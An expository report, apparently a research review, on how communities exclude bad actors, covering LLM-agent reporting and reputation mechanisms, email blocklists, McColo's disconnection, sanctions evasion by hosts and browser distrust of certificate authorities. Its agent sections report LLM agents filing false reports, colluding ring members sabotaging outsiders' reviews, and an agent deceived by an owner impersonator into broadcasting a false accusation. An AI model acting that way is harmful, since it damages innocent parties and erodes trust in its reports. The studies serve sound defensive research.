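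| Reporting record | Reputation, symmetric rule | Reputation, escalating rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 valid, 2 false | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 50 valid, 50 false | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 90 valid, 10 false | 0.89 | 0.36 |

A dishonest agent that never lets its reputation drop below 2/3 can file at most 33 false reports out of 100 under the symmetric rule and at most 5 under the escalating rule.

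The last row of the table shows a drawback of the escalating rule. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if an agent files false reports at any constant rate, its reputation eventually falls to zero. The rule penalizes lies and honest mistakes alike, so a diligent agent that is right nine times out of ten also eventually loses its influence. After 27 valid reports and 3 mistaken ones, its reputation is about 0.60, and it can no longer trigger a check alone. This may not matter much in 15 rounds, but a permanent community would probably have to let old mistakes expire.

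### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt compared the five mechanisms in 12 settings, one for each combination of the three environments and the four kinds of bad agent. They ran each setting with eight random seeds. As the rounds passed, they recorded what share of the violators and what share of the compliant agents each mechanism had removed.

Their score is the area under the curve that plots the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, divided by the area for a mechanism that removes agents at random. Random removal scores 1, and a mechanism that has always removed twice as large a share of violators as of compliant agents scores 2.

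| Mechanism | Settings in which it came first | Settings in which it came second | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 7 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first more often, but all five of its wins were in settings where the prompt had suggested or demanded false reports. This makes sense because every rejected accusation gave the platform a chance to ban a bad agent. Among the fine-tuned chatbots, however, Backfire did worse than random removal. A platform might therefore choose Backfire if it knew it faced deliberate false accusers, but EscRepVote would be safer if it did not know what to expect. EscRepVote also used less computation for checking than Checked did in 8 of the 12 settings.

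A mechanism can score high by avoiding false exclusions, even if many violators remain. Under the score's definition, a mechanism that removes half the compliant agents cannot score above 4, while one that removes only a tenth of them could reach 20.

The score also measures containment, not deterrence. An agent that breaks a norm once counts as a violator for the whole run, even if it behaves well afterward. If the threat of a ban had reformed such an agent, the score would not count that as a success for the group.

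### What the simulations leave out

The researchers decided in advance which agents would be good and which bad. Real agents may behave well for months and then cheat when the stakes rise, or treat different partners differently. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that the division into two types is a simplification, and that a sophisticated attacker could target the checker, for instance by wording a post to mislead it.

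Another language model, GPT-5 Mini, produced the official list of violators. A stronger model did a more thorough review and agreed with GPT-5 Mini on 81% to 89% of the agents, depending on the environment. GPT-5 Mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger model found. GPT-5 Mini could also read the agents' private reasoning, which the small checker could not, so the checker was sometimes marked on offences it had no way of detecting.

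The simulations also provide little evidence about powerful members. All the agents start with equal influence, none depends on a particular other agent, and the platform loses nothing by banning one. Real agents might hesitate even to report a member whose services they need.

Banned agents also never come back. If they could return under a new name, a discredited accuser would benefit from doing so, since newcomers start with a reputation of 0.67. Johnson proposes giving newcomers little weight, which would remove this advantage but make it harder for a new member that saw a real offence to get anyone to investigate it.

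### False accusations by allies

A lone accuser who gets a rival removed shares the benefit with all the remaining competitors, while a group of allies can keep more of it among themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Reviews Gate Access*, using a simulated scientific conference where 50 language-model agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's. Reviewers could score a rival's paper two levels lower than they thought it deserved. Doing so carried a 1% risk of an audit, after which the reviewer could not submit papers for two rounds.

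Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five, whose members tried to get as many of their ring's papers accepted as possible. When the number of submissions had a fixed limit, ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked down outsiders' papers in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for other reviewers. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30% and 13%.

The shared goal explains only part of the difference. Even when Li and colleagues told ring members to care only about their own papers, the members marked down outsiders more often than the other reviewers did (39% versus 12% for DeepSeek, and 26% versus 15% for Qwen). This fits Del Giudice and colleagues' finding that agents side with those who share their label. However, the instructions listed sabotage as an option, so the experiment does not show that agents would have thought of it themselves.

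### Slander among agents that judge for themselves

False accusations may do less harm if each agent decides for itself whom to deal with. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents chose whether to help each new partner based on their own experience and a public log of gossip. The researchers added two attackers that never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the eight models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The more capable models compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted the lies.

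These attackers were fairly easy to discredit because they also treated everyone badly. An agent that behaved well and lied only about its rivals would be harder to expose. Zhu and colleagues also compared average earnings, which do not show how often an innocent agent lost help because of a lie.

A community that pools its ratings needs enough honest members to outvote slanderers. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that followed simple rules and did not use language models. Slanderers that gave everyone the worst rating did almost no harm while they were a minority, but as their share approached half, the system misjudged nearly all the honest agents. Slanderers may reach that share without much difficulty, because one operator can run many agents.

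Chard and colleagues also found that strict exclusion can limit the evidence about suspected agents. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified almost every agent that persistently gave wrong answers. When they dealt only with well-rated partners, it identified hardly any, because suspects received few further requests and therefore few further ratings. A group that excludes suspects at the first bad sign may never find out which suspicions were right.

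### A reputation system in use

A single bad rating should not ruin an agent. In Cairn, the rating service that Chard and colleagues built, one rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to about 0.46. ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, lets anyone record feedback about AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. It does not limit the effect of a single rating.

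Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 150,000 of these records. The simplest way to score an agent is to average its ratings, but a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Submitting a rating typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents, depending on the blockchain. On each of the three blockchains they studied, at least 98.7% of the records contained no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

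The system's specification warns against averaging all ratings and says users should choose which reviewers to trust. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to assess reviewers did not yet exist. They also traced between 59% and 91% of reviewers to shared sources of funds, which suggests coordination without proving it. Much of the suspicious feedback looked like automated attempts to build reputations. The feedback is therefore better evidence that someone could cheaply destroy a rival's score than that agents were already doing so.

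An agent may also spread a false accusation because someone has deceived it. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person impersonated an agent's owner and accused someone of a very serious act. The agent agreed to put the accused on its ban list, emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Weighting reports by each agent's past accuracy would not have helped much, because a newly deceived agent may have an excellent record.

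## Email blocklists in practice

Email is probably the longest-running case of independent machines automatically shutting one another out. Any server on the internet can try to deliver mail to any other, and no central authority admits or expels servers. Spammers exploited this openness, and in 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie began publishing a list of addresses that sent spam so that other operators could refuse mail from them. Mail servers have consulted such lists ever since, usually without a person reviewing each decision.

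In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how widely email operators use blocklists. They searched 190 million bounce messages that Coremail, a large Chinese email company, received between June 2022 and September 2023. Servers for 307,244 domains had refused mail because of a blocklist. Of these, 288,514 used lists from Spamhaus, an organisation that has tracked spammers since 1998. The next most popular provider, SpamCop, had 15,825. These are minimum figures, because some bounce messages do not name the list.

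### One lookup

Suppose a server at the internet address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message.

1. It connects to the receiving server, which can see its address before any part of the message arrives.
2. The receiving server reverses the address to get 99.2.0.192 and adds the domain name of the list. It then looks up the result in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites. The reversal is necessary because domain names put their most general part last.
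3. If the address is not on the list, the answer is that no such name exists. If it is, the answer is a number beginning with 127, which looks like an internet address but is really a code.
4. The receiving server accepts the message or refuses it. After a refusal, the sender gets an error message, which often names the list.

Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, recommends that lists also publish a short text giving the reason for each entry, which the receiving server can copy into the error message. The code itself shows which kind of list the address is on. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* gives these codes for a query that covers its main address lists:

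| Code | List | Why the address is there |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.2 | Spamhaus Blocklist | Investigators have linked it to spammers or to businesses that serve them |
| 127.0.0.3 | Combined Spam Sources | Automated systems have linked it to suspicious mail |
| 127.0.0.4 | Exploits Blocklist | Malware has infected a computer that uses it |
| 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 | Policy Blocklist | It belongs to a range, such as home broadband, that should not send mail directly |

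A lookup typically takes a few milliseconds, and refusing a message at this stage saves the work of scanning it. Lewis and Sergeant note that operators can instead have a filter treat a listing as one factor in a score, so that an otherwise unsuspicious message still gets through.

A mail server can misread a blocklist's answer. Spamhaus sends error codes to servers that make too many free queries, and these begin with 127, just as the codes for listings do. Spamhaus' *Your email has bounced back from the recipient* warns that a server that does not recognise the error codes may treat every incoming message as listed.

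### How an address gets on a list

Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, whatever the message says and whether or not it is legal. This makes offences easier to detect. List-keepers set up email addresses that nobody uses, called spam traps, and leave them where spammers collect addresses. Nobody has asked for mail at these addresses, so a sender who writes to one probably didn't get permission from the other people on their mailing list either.

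Traps work best against high-volume senders. If one address in 100,000 is a trap, someone who mails a million addresses will hit about ten traps and has about one chance in 22,000 of missing them all. Someone who mails a hundred has about one chance in a thousand of hitting a trap.

Honest senders can also hit spam traps. Some traps use domains that look like misspellings of popular ones, so a mistyped address can send a message to a trap. Li and colleagues found that Coremail's customers tried to send about 188,000 messages to Spamhaus traps in 15 months, a small share of their mail.

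The main Spamhaus Blocklist also relies on investigators, who list addresses used to host spammers' websites or sell software to spammers, even if those addresses send no spam. According to Spamhaus, the list usually has 30,000 to 40,000 entries, some of which cover whole ranges of addresses.

The Policy Blocklist is different because it includes addresses that may never have been misused. According to Spamhaus, someone who runs a properly configured mail server at a fixed address can have that address removed in about 15 minutes. Like the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe, the list puts a small burden on honest newcomers. It also keeps out infected home computers whose owners do not know they are sending mail.

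### Removal and escalation

When Spamhaus adds an address to its main list, it notifies the internet provider or hosting company responsible, and only that company can request removal. A customer who has been sending spam therefore has to fix the problem and persuade the provider that it is fixed, and the provider has to explain the fix to Spamhaus. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* adds that removal is always free and that Spamhaus alone decides whether to remove an entry. It rebuilds the list every five minutes, so a removal takes effect quickly.

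Spamhaus also publishes informational listings, which warn a provider about bad behaviour without blocking any mail. It can also escalate a listing to cover the provider's own servers, neighbouring addresses or the provider's entire network. Under its policy in 2026, reasons for escalation include a provider ignoring listings for a long time or claiming to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back. In a presentation, Spamhaus (2024) described escalation as a rarely used last resort and also listed dishonesty and refusal to act as triggers.

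Spamhaus justifies escalation as protection for its users, but escalation also pressures providers. Suppose a hosting company has 2,000 ordinary customers who each pay $20 a month and a spammer who pays $1,000. The company profits from keeping the spammer as long as Spamhaus lists only the spammer's address. If an escalated listing would drive away more than 50 ordinary customers, the company does better by removing the spammer. Like Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe, Spamhaus treats failure to act against an offender as an offence. However, escalation also blocks mail from customers who had no say in the company's decision.

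Other list-keepers have different rules. Li and colleagues found that most remove entries automatically after a time and keep repeat offenders listed for longer. Three of the 29 providers they studied charged up to $500 for early removal. NordSpam (2018), a small list, had no automatic expiry.

### How much spam the lists stop

Combining several kinds of list gives the best results. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (2021), a commercial service from Spamhaus caught 99.63% of spam, 97.59% of phishing mail and 94.02% of malware, and blocked no legitimate mail. Complete filtering products, which also examine the content of messages, did slightly better in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026). One of them, from Coro, caught 99.925% of spam in June 2026 without blocking legitimate mail. However, much of the spam in these tests comes from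 traps, so the results may overstate how well a service works if it also relies on traps.

Address blocklists catch less spam on their own than they used to. *An In-depth Analysis of Spam and Spammers* (2010) cites an early study in which 80% of spam sources were on at least one of seven popular lists. Spammers have since become better at hiding where their mail comes from. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through residential proxies, which relay traffic through other people's home connections. When servers gave a reason for refusing a message, they cited a blocklisted address in 30% of cases and suspicious content in 69%. Blocklists could account for a larger share of all refusals, because servers cut off many connections before the message was sent, often without an explanation.

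Blocklists also differ in what they block. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked about 1.2 million domains against the filters of Cisco, Quad9 and Cloudflare. Roughly 5,700 domains (0.47%) were blocked by at least one filter, but only seven were blocked by all of them. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three lists of dangerous domains using a week of real traffic from June 2025, and two of the lists had no matches in common. Both studies concern web domains, where lists may specialise in different threats, so email lists may overlap more.

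Exclusion is weaker when blocklists disagree, because an offender on one list can still deal with everyone who uses another. Email largely avoids this problem because so many operators use Spamhaus, but this also means that its wrong listings take effect as widely as its correct ones.

### Innocent users

An internet address does not reliably identify one person. Many customers of an internet provider may share an address, and a provider may reassign an address to a different customer every day. Blocking the address can therefore punish people who have never sent spam.

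Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, searched 151 public blocklists, covering spam and other kinds of abuse, for addresses that were shared or had passed from one user to another. They collected the lists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020. They found shared addresses by looking for several people using the file-sharing network BitTorrent from the same address at the same time. They found reassigned addresses using records from measurement devices that volunteers had connected to their home networks.

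| | Shared addresses | Addresses that changed hands daily |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lists with at least one | 60% | 53% |
| Number found, out of 2.2 million listed addresses | 29,700 | 22,700 |
| Average time on a list | 10 days | 3 days |

Entries stayed on a list for nine days on average, though some reused addresses stayed for all 44 days of the longer collection period. For most shared addresses, the researchers detected only two users, but in the worst cases there were at least 78. All these figures are probably far too low, because the method misses anyone who does not use BitTorrent and most networks have no measurement device.

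Of the 65 operators who answered a survey by Ramanathan and colleagues, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Among the 34 who answered questions about address reuse, 76% thought that reassigning addresses to different users made lists inaccurate, and 56% thought the same about sharing an address among users.

The burden falls more heavily on some regions than others. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed explain that North America and Europe received most of the older kind of internet address, so providers in Africa and South Asia must share each one among more customers. They studied websites that use Cloudflare, a company that protects sites from attack. These sites limited traffic from widely shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, although bots accounted for a smaller share of the shared-address traffic on average (7%, compared with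 13.1%). The same bias could affect email, but the study did not test this.

A bad record can also pass to a new owner. In the mailing-list thread *We bought a /22 and +400 IPs are listed in SORBS* (Hodger, 2016), the buyer of 1,024 addresses found more than 400 of them already on the SORBS blocklist. Experienced operators can be listed too. In August 2025, members of NANOG (2025), a group of North American network operators, discovered that Spamhaus had listed their mailing list's server. One member complained that Spamhaus gave little explanation, while another said that Spamhaus normally resolved such problems quickly.

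### Does the threat deter anyone?

Honest senders change their behaviour to avoid a listing. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) describes sending 111,951 messages to warn the owners of domains with faulty email settings, at no more than one message a second to avoid being blocklisted. At that rate, the job must have taken at least 31 hours. Twilio, which sends mail for other businesses, says in its *blocklist provider insights* that it contacts customers who appear on Spamhaus's list and works with them to improve their practices. The consultancy Word to the Wise advises listed senders to stop writing to anyone who has not shown that they want the mail.

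All these senders would lose something valuable if other servers refused their mail. A spammer may lose only an address, and Li and colleagues report that one can be rented for less than a cent. The loss from exclusion, d in the deterrence condition, is then close to zero, so lists work mainly by containment for such spammers. Lists may also discourage some people from starting to send spam, but those people do not appear in the data.

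### Who checks the list-keepers?

A sender who thinks a listing is unfair can sue. In 2006, e360 Insight, a marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for calling it a spammer. Spamhaus was based in Britain and stopped defending the case, so the court ruled against it by default, and no court ever examined whether e360 had sent spam. The judge awarded e360 about $11.7 million and ordered Spamhaus to remove the company from its list, but Spamhaus did not comply. e360 then asked the judge to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended, which would have disrupted lookups around the world, but he refused. After an appeal, the award fell to $27,002 in 2010, and in 2011 an appeals court cut it to $3 because e360 had not proved its losses.

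In March 2013, after Spamhaus listed a Dutch hosting company called CyberBunker, attackers flooded Spamhaus with up to about 300 gigabits of data a second, the largest attack of its kind on record at the time. Spamhaus's website went down for a time, but Spamhaus says that its lookup service, which now has more than 80 servers around the world, has never been unavailable since it began in 2001. An organisation that excludes others needs to be able to survive their retaliation, and a small list run by volunteers may not.

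Mail operators can stop using a list, which should be the strongest check on it. But an operator sees the spam that gets through and rarely hears about legitimate mail that the list blocked, because the sender receives the error message. Operators are therefore more likely to notice when a list is too lenient than when it is too strict. Software developers provide some oversight. Apache SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, includes a list by default only if it meets certain conditions. For example, the list must not deliberately give wrong answers to users who make too many queries.

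Large companies have more influence over list-keepers than ordinary operators do. In the study by Li and colleagues, Microsoft's Outlook service handled mail for about 60% of the domains that used blocklists. Spamhaus would therefore lose much of its reach if Microsoft alone stopped using it.

Michelle Sullivan founded the blocklist SORBS in Australia in 2001 to list servers that would forward anyone's mail, then a major source of spam. According to heise online's *Blocked out*, SORBS sometimes blocked harmless address ranges, spammers constantly attacked it, and it changed hands several times. Its last owner, the security company Proofpoint, switched it off on 5 June 2024, citing "sustainability" without giving details. In *sorbs is gone*, Sullivan (2024) announced that she would lose her job as part of the closure.

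Spammers reportedly tried to acquire the domain name of the SORBS blocklist. Many mail servers probably still queried it, so a new owner could have told them that every address was listed, or that none was. Proofpoint, which ran SORBS, planned to empty the lists and keep the domain on special servers. A community that relies on a shared list therefore has to decide what happens to the list when its operator leaves.

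Mistakes matter more when others reuse a list for harsher penalties. Li and colleagues followed about 220,000 newly registered domains for a month in 2024. Blocklists included 7,019 of them, and registries, the companies that manage domain endings such as .xyz, appeared to have deleted 398 of those. Under four endings, registries deleted every listed domain, so the owners lost their websites as well as their email. The researchers also found that outsiders could get honest senders onto the lists of 14 providers, only five of which acknowledged the problem when told.

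### The largest mail providers

Spammers also use Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. A small company that blocked all mail from Gmail would stop some spam but also lose messages from many of its customers, who would probably blame the company. This gives Gmail a lot of power in the email system.

Blocklist operators do list individual servers that belong to large providers. Li and colleagues identified 50,987 servers that sent mail for popular providers and websites, and checked the blocklists every 12 hours for two months. Spamhaus listed 17% of the servers at some point, including some that sent mail for Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo, and 77% appeared on at least one blocklist. Gmail can manage without a few servers because it authorises more than 300,000 addresses to send its mail, although many may not be in use. But about half of the popular domains had fewer than 20 servers, so a few listings could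 stop much of their mail.

Even a limited listing can make a large company act. In August 2010, Spamhaus listed some of Google's addresses because spammers were abusing Google Docs. Google quickly fixed the problem, and Spamhaus removed the listing. Complying was easy for Google, so the episode does not show that a listing could force it to give up something valuable.

Large providers can also exclude others on their own terms. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to prove which domain the mail comes from and to let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. Senders must also keep spam reports below 0.3% of their messages, or 15 for every 5,000. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft began to require proof of the sender's domain in 2025. According to *Shining Light into the Tunnel*,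 Gmail also rates internet providers by how much spam they send and may block mail from those with a poor rating.

These rules probably change senders' behaviour more than most blocklists could, because few businesses could manage if they lost contact with everyone who uses Gmail. They also make offenders easier to identify, since a proven domain name is better evidence of who sent a message than a shared address is. But the same company writes the rules, judges whether a sender has broken them and carries out the penalty. A small mail operator could copy Google's rules but could not realistically enforce them against Google, an imbalance that Emerson's account of power predicts.

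### From mail servers to AI agents

AI agents could use the same kind of lookup before they deal with a stranger. Each agent's operator could choose which list to use and whether to refuse listed agents or only treat them with more caution. List-keepers could also escalate as they do with email, first notifying the operator of a misbehaving agent, then listing the operator's other agents if nothing changed.

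Internet addresses would identify these agents poorly. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, where one customer's misconduct can affect the next customer. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) cites a finding that thousands of addresses at popular cloud companies are blocked because of spam. A list of agents would need identifiers that stay with the operator and cost more than a cent to replace.

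Spam is also unusually easy to detect. It goes out in bulk to people who did not ask for it, so a list-keeper can catch it with traps without relying on reports from competitors, which Ye and Steinhardt found unreliable. Traps could also catch an AI agent that sends the same fraudulent offer to thousands of strangers, but they would probably miss one that cheats a single business partner once a month. A list-keeper would then have to judge conflicting accounts of what happened.

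If most agents come to depend on models from a few companies, those companies may be as hard to exclude as Gmail. Other operators could still refuse individual agents, much as Spamhaus lists individual servers, but would struggle to refuse every agent that runs on a popular model. The model companies could also cut off an operator's access to their models, which a shared blocklist cannot do.

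## Disconnected networks and distrusted certificate authorities

A blocklist entry stops an offender's mail but leaves its servers online. Two harsher kinds of exclusion can cut a company off from almost everyone at once. The networks that link a hosting company to the rest of the internet can stop carrying its traffic, and browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities. Companies excluded in these ways have ranged from very small firms to a market leader, so their cases offer some evidence on whether size protects an offender.

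### McColo

McColo was a company in San Jose, California, that rented out servers. Its customers included the operators of botnets, which are networks of computers that malware has taken over. The operators used McColo's servers to send the infected computers instructions on what spam to send. These botnets sent more than 75% of the world's spam, as Martin reported in *Spam levels recover* (2009).

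Like other hosting companies, McColo paid larger networks to carry its traffic. Its two suppliers were Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. People had complained about McColo for years without result. Then Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, spent four months collecting evidence from security companies and showed it to both suppliers, according to Claburn's *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (2008). Both cut McColo off on 11 November 2008.

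McColo's suppliers probably lost little revenue by disconnecting it. In *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (2008), Krebs described McColo as a relatively small firm, and each supplier lost one customer. McColo was responsible for enormous harm, but hardly anyone except criminals depended on it.

Spam fell immediately. Google measured a drop of 70%, the security company IronPort 66% and Spamhaus about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* suggests that the low ones came from people who counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Suppose 100 spam messages arrive, 80 of them from botnets, and the disconnection stops 60 of the botnet messages. Someone who counts every message sees a 60% fall. But if a blocklist already stops 95% of botnet spam and nothing else, 24 messages get past it before the disconnection and 21 afterwards,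 a fall of only 12.5%.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found a similar effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Mail refused because its sender was blocklisted fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole, so blocklists became less useful for a while. The provider discarded 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the disconnection, and about 50,000 a day afterwards. The disconnection mostly removed crude spam that was already easy to catch.

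### How long the effect lasted

Four days after the disconnection, McColo found a reseller that connected it to a third network, Telia. The botnets started sending spam again, and Telia cut the connection within hours. If Telia had kept McColo connected, the other two networks would have achieved almost nothing. The exclusion therefore depended on every possible supplier refusing to serve McColo.

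The botnet operators could move to other hosts. Spamhaus reported that many of their control servers had come to McColo from Atrivo, another American host that had gone offline shortly before, and that some were already moving to Russia. Spam began to rise again after two weeks. By late January 2009 it had grown by 156% since November, according to Google's *2008* (2009). If that growth is measured from the low point, spam was back to about 77% of its old level. It fully recovered in the second half of March, about four months after the disconnection.

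Later disconnections had even shorter effects. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after the provider 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after the loss of another provider, Real Host. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that spammers responded to McColo's disconnection by building sturdier botnets, or by running them below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. If so, the spammers had reduced their loss from exclusion (d in the deterrence condition) by preparing for it.

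The disconnection therefore contained the botnets for a few months without deterring their operators. It may have frightened other hosting companies into turning such customers away, but the spam figures don't measure that. Spamhaus expected spammers to infect many more computers to replace those they had lost, and assumed the shutdown had disrupted any police investigations of McColo's customers.

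### Returning under a new name

A government can exclude a hosting company by banning business with it. On 20 May 2025 the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions, a British-registered host, and the two Moldovan brothers who ran it, for enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) used public records of internet addresses to trace what happened to the company's network.

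| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Stark transferred most of the address blocks it was moving to UFO Hosting, a new Russian company |
| 8 May | The press reported a leaked list of planned sanctions that included the brothers |
| 13–16 May | A new company, PQ Hosting Plus, appeared in the records and took over Stark's network number |
| 20 May | The sanctions took effect |
| 29 May | Stark's parent company announced that the business was now THE.Hosting, and address blocks began moving to a Dutch company, WorkTitans |
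| 24 June | WorkTitans had its own network number |

Recorded Future, a security company, concluded that the sanctions were largely ineffective because the service continued without serious disruption. The sanctions named a company and two people, but the company's useful assets were blocks of internet addresses, which it could transfer to another company in days. Friedman and Resnick's members returned with no record because nobody could recognise them, but investigators recognised this business within weeks, partly because the new companies' records shared an email address. Recognising it was not enough, because the legal ban did not automatically apply to the assets' new owner.

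The sanctions also did not cut one of Stark's main connections to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) identified this connection as the Dutch provider MIRhosting. On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, Dutch investigators arrested two men linked to MIRhosting and WorkTitans on suspicion of making resources available to sanctioned parties, and seized more than 800 servers. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), MIRhosting's founder denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions, and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared.

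Seizing the servers was more forceful than banning a name, but it also affected more people. THE.Hosting told its customers, some of whom were probably innocent, that the data on their servers was lost and that the company could not recover it.

Governments may also disagree about whom to exclude. In November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia announced sanctions on several Russian hosting businesses. Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that the American government described one of them as a front for Aeza, a host it had sanctioned that July. But Aeza was not on the European Union's sanctions list and could continue operating in the EU, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. When an embargo leaves out a large market, the offender has a good alternative to the markets that exclude it.

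A year of sanctions and arrests seems to have disrupted the criminal hosting trade. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes established hosts losing ground to newcomers while demand stayed strong. In one case, a customer on a criminal forum complained that a well-known host's service had been down for days. The forum banned the host, and regular customers left.

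Intel 471 also notes that criminals now often rent disposable virtual servers and hide among the ordinary customers of large cloud companies. This is harder to stop by disconnection, because a network could drop McColo and upset hardly anyone, but dropping a large cloud company would take thousands of legitimate websites offline. As with the large mail providers, networks can block individual addresses much more easily than they can exclude the company.

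### How a browser excludes a certificate authority

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website presents a certificate, a digital document that links the site's address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks that an applicant controls an address before signing the certificate.

1. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, called a root store. The list contains the authorities' top-level certificates, or roots.
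2. The browser checks whether a chain of signatures connects the website's certificate to a root on the list.
3. If it does, the page opens normally. If not, the browser shows a full-page warning, and most visitors turn back.

Almost any authority on a browser's trusted list can vouch for any website, so one careless authority endangers the customers of all the others. A browser maker can exclude an authority by releasing an update that removes its roots or limits which of its certificates the browser accepts. The authority can still issue certificates, but websites have little use for certificates that trigger browser warnings.

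Google maintains the root store for its browser Chrome. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) says that an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it in the store. So if two authorities pose the same risk, the one that more websites rely on has a better case for staying.

### Small and large authorities

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority. Its parent company said that selling website certificates had earned it less than €100,000 in the first half of 2011. That summer an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites that someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked some certificates but did not tell the browser makers. They found out at the end of August, after an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome.

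Comodo, then one of the largest authorities, had suffered a similar attack in March of the same year. An intruder broke into a reseller's account and obtained nine certificates, including ones for the sign-in pages of Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo quickly revoked them and told the browser makers, who blocked the certificates but continued to trust the company.

Symantec, the market leader, lost its place six years later. Google reported that Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015. AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority* summarises its offence as repeated improper issuance. Google's engineers counted at least 30,000 certificates from partners that Symantec had not supervised properly, but Symantec said only 127 were faulty. Google proposed restrictions in March 2017 and settled on a final plan in July, after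 a long public argument.

Entrust was much smaller, with well under 1% of the market, although its customers included banks and governments. In June 2024, Google cited years of incident reports that showed "a pattern of concerning behaviors", according to file-hippo.netlify.app's *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024). Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) reports that Entrust revoked faulty certificates very late. Sectigo, a competitor, invited Entrust's customers to switch in the same article, but Google's announcement supports the main accusation.

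The latest two distrusted authorities were Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary, which mainly served customers in their own countries. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) announced on 30 May 2025 that they would be excluded, again because of a pattern of failures rather than a single attack.

The times in the table are measured from the announcement of each decision. For Entrust, Chunghwa and Netlock, the second figure is calculated for a certificate obtained on the last permitted day and valid for 398 days, the maximum at the time.

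| Authority | Share of the market | Time to full effect | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Tiny, except in the Netherlands | 8 days in Firefox, about two weeks for Microsoft's Dutch users | Bankrupt three weeks after the attack became public |
| Comodo, 2011 | Among the three largest | Not excluded | Continued, and took the name Sectigo in 2018 |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | More than 30% | About 15 months | Sold to DigiCert for $950 million and a stake in the buyer |
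| Entrust, 2024 | Well under 1% | 4½ months for new certificates, up to 17½ for old ones | Sold certificates through SSL.com, then sold the business to Sectigo |
| Chunghwa and Netlock, 2025 | Small and mostly national | 2 months for new certificates, up to 15 for old ones | Chunghwa remained a large telephone company |

Removing a root is often routine. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stops trusting a root for websites when the root's key is more than 15 years old, according to its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. On 1 July 2026, Chrome removed three roots that belonged to DigiCert, one of the largest authorities. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* explains that Chrome now requires separate roots for website certificates. No one had accused DigiCert of an offence, so removals like these are not evidence that browser makers punish large authorities.

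### Did size protect them?

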